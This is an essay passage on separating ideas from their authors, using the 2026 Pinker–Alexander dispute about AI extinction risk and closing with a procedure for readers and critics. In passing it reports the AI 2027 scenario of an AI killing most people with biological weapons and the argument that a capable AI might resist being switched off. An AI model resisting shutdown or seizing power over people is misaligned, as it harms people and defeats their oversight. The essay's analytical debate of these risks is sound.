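One commenter separates the order in which people think from the order in which they write, which seems to be the best way to resolve this dispute. On this view, the main rule is to evaluate the ideas *in your own head* before you evaluate the person. A text that opens with an attack is some evidence that its author also thought in that order, but many people work out their reasons carefully and then put the conclusion at the top.

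In the experiments, reviewers who knew the author's name judged the same content differently, so anyone who wants an undistorted view of the content should form it before learning who wrote it.

They don't support the rule about writing, and nobody in the dispute produced an experiment that did. The defender only said which result they would bet on, though the bet is reasonable. In the experiment on attacks against scientists, alleging a conflict of interest lowered belief in a claim as much as criticizing the research did. If seven readers in ten stop after the first third of an article, and that third contains only accusations, most readers leave with a lower opinion of the author and no way to tell whether the author deserves it.

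So Davis seems to be right about what kind of rule this is, and the defender about what usually happens to people who ignore it. Whether a critic should bring up Yudkowsky depends on the subject. A critic who thinks that animals are conscious should argue that and can leave him out, but one who thinks people trust Yudkowsky too much has to talk about him, and should be open about this from the start. Ben Garfinkel's post on the same question named Yudkowsky in its title and moved quickly to a list of dated predictions that readers could look up. Omnizoid also stated the thesis first, which was fair, but then took too long to give the evidence.

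### Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026, Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued in public about AI extinction risk and about each other. On 20 September, Alexander complained on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a debate.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" that rewards put-downs. He recalled that in the only one he had done, an opponent began by calling his hair effeminate. He praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity and denied having called him names. He stood by his claim that most stories of AI doom are preposterous, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

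The letter also contained arguments about AI. *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, summarises some of them. Pinker thinks the usual stories confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. He also admits he underestimated how capable language models would become.

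Alexander replied with an open letter of his own. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth and said he had proposed one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and discuss his honour afterwards.

Pinker (2026) published a much longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Robbins (2026) awards points to both men in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical summary in Rand's voice. According to Robbins, they agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over power willingly.

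The table sorts their main moves by what each could change in a reader's mind.

| Move | Kind | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander quotes Pinker's argument that intelligence is not a single quantity and that knowledge requires experiments | Object-level | How capable AI can become |
| Alexander answers that each generation of models has been better at nearly everything | Object-level | How capable AI can become |
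| Pinker separates intelligence from a desire to dominate, according to IT之家 | Object-level | Whether AI would have dangerous goals |
| The two disagree about AI's dependence on people, according to Robbins | Object-level | Whether people could stop it |
| Alexander lists Pinker's low expectations of language models | Track record | How far to trust Pinker's word on future capabilities |
| Pinker points to the date in *AI 2027* | Track record, too early to score | How far to trust Alexander's word on timing |
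| Alexander calls Pinker's writing dishonorable | Personal attack | At most, how far to trust Pinker's descriptions of his opponents |

Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, however hard intelligence is to define, and that the same process will produce GPT-7 and its successors. He cites research in which a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' scores on very different tests. He also recalls a joke paper that used reasoning like Pinker's to argue that no machine, not even a cruise ship, could be bigger than a human, since a thing can be long but thin.

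This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence can't be compared, but a weaker one to the point about experiments. A system could beat people on every test and still have to wait six weeks to see whether a cell culture grows. Alexander mentions that an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but mathematics doesn't require a laboratory. The need for experiments probably limits how fast an AI system could gain power over the physical world more than how much it could eventually gain.

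Neither man's argument about capability bears much on what a capable system would try to do. A reader who doubts the argument for AI extinction risk mainly because engineers might give AI safe goals should barely change their view after reading either. Pinker's point about domination is more relevant to that reader. The usual reply is that a system could have reason to resist being switched off without wanting to dominate. A reader should look for where Pinker answers that reply, and can skip the passages about duels.

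Alexander says that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would get much smarter. In 2022 the two took part in a discussion about why GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that later versions would solve such problems and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 did. An opponent of Pinker's chose these examples, which is normally a reason for caution, but here there is other evidence. Aaronson wrote at the time, in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, that Pinker was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, and Pinker has now conceded that he expected too little.

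The three doubts are versions of one expectation, so they should count as little more than one mistake. That mistake is still reason enough to give Pinker's word little weight if he says that AI is about to stop improving. It has no bearing on his arguments, and it should barely change how much weight his word gets on whether a capable AI would be hostile, since people's short-run accuracy in the forecasting tournament had almost no relation to their estimates of extinction risk.

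Pinker makes a similar move when he notes that *AI 2027* gave 2027, about six weeks away when he wrote, as the most likely year. In that scenario, AI overtakes people in 2027, but the killing in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030. As he acknowledges, the authors' median dates were also somewhat later than their most likely one. An uneventful 2027 would count against their timing, but it would not show that their account of the danger was wrong.

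Pinker's distinction between ideas and persons is sound, and the word "preposterous" does apply to a scenario, but he has not always kept to the distinction so strictly. In a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people worried about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. The remark about membership is guilt by association, but the one about a habit is a criticism of method. Readers can test it because Pinker describes the habit as starting from a few assumptions and then adding one doubtful step after another.

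Long chains of doubtful steps make a conclusion less likely. If each of an argument's five steps has an 80 percent chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 33 percent chance. At 70 percent per step, the chance is 17 percent. Pinker reports that Alexander puts the risk between one in five and one in three, which is about the same range. So a reader can accept Pinker's complaint about long chains and still arrive at a figure like Alexander's. To show that the risk is negligible, one has to show that some particular step is very unlikely.

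Alexander's most serious personal charge, in a post that Pinker reproduces, is that Pinker has made or spread claims that people fear AI only because they are male, or that they can't be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker says the accusation puzzles him. Even if the accusation is entirely true, it doesn't change the probability that AI will kill everyone, though readers should then rely less on Pinker's account of what his opponents believe and read them directly.

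The exchange also tests Yudkowsky's rule, because Alexander both kept and broke it. He answered the arguments before defending his attack on Pinker's honour, but he had already announced the attack in his opening paragraphs. This seems to have done little damage to his case about GPT models, which readers can judge without any opinion of Pinker, but it may have done more to the conversation. Pinker headed his first section "Really? Really?", after the questions Alexander had imagined humiliating him with on a stage. Robbins complains that the public "sees a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they disagree about. The calm man's manner would be weak evidence about AI even if he had the better record.

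### A procedure for readers and critics

For a reader:

1. Cover the author's name, or ask someone to send you the text without it. If you already know who wrote it, imagine the same words from somebody on the other side of the dispute.
2. Write down how likely you now think the conclusion is, and which premise seems weakest.
3. Look at the name, and list the premises you took on trust. The author's competence, honesty and interests are relevant to those.
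4. Change your figure if you need to, and write the reason next to it. If the only reason you can find is that you admire or dislike the author, change it back.

For a critic:

1. Decide whether you are disputing a claim or the trust that people place in its author, and say which in the first few lines.
2. If you are disputing the claim, try to write the whole piece without mentioning the author's character. Add a personal remark at the end only if it tells readers something they need.
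3. If you are disputing the trust, give your best example straight after your thesis, with a date and enough context for readers to check it. Include the author's successes.
4. Choose a word for the mistake that your evidence can support. "Wrong" requires a refutation, and "dishonest" requires evidence of what the author knew.
5. Say how readers should change their minds. They may have reason to give the author's word less weight, but they can't conclude from this that the claim is false.
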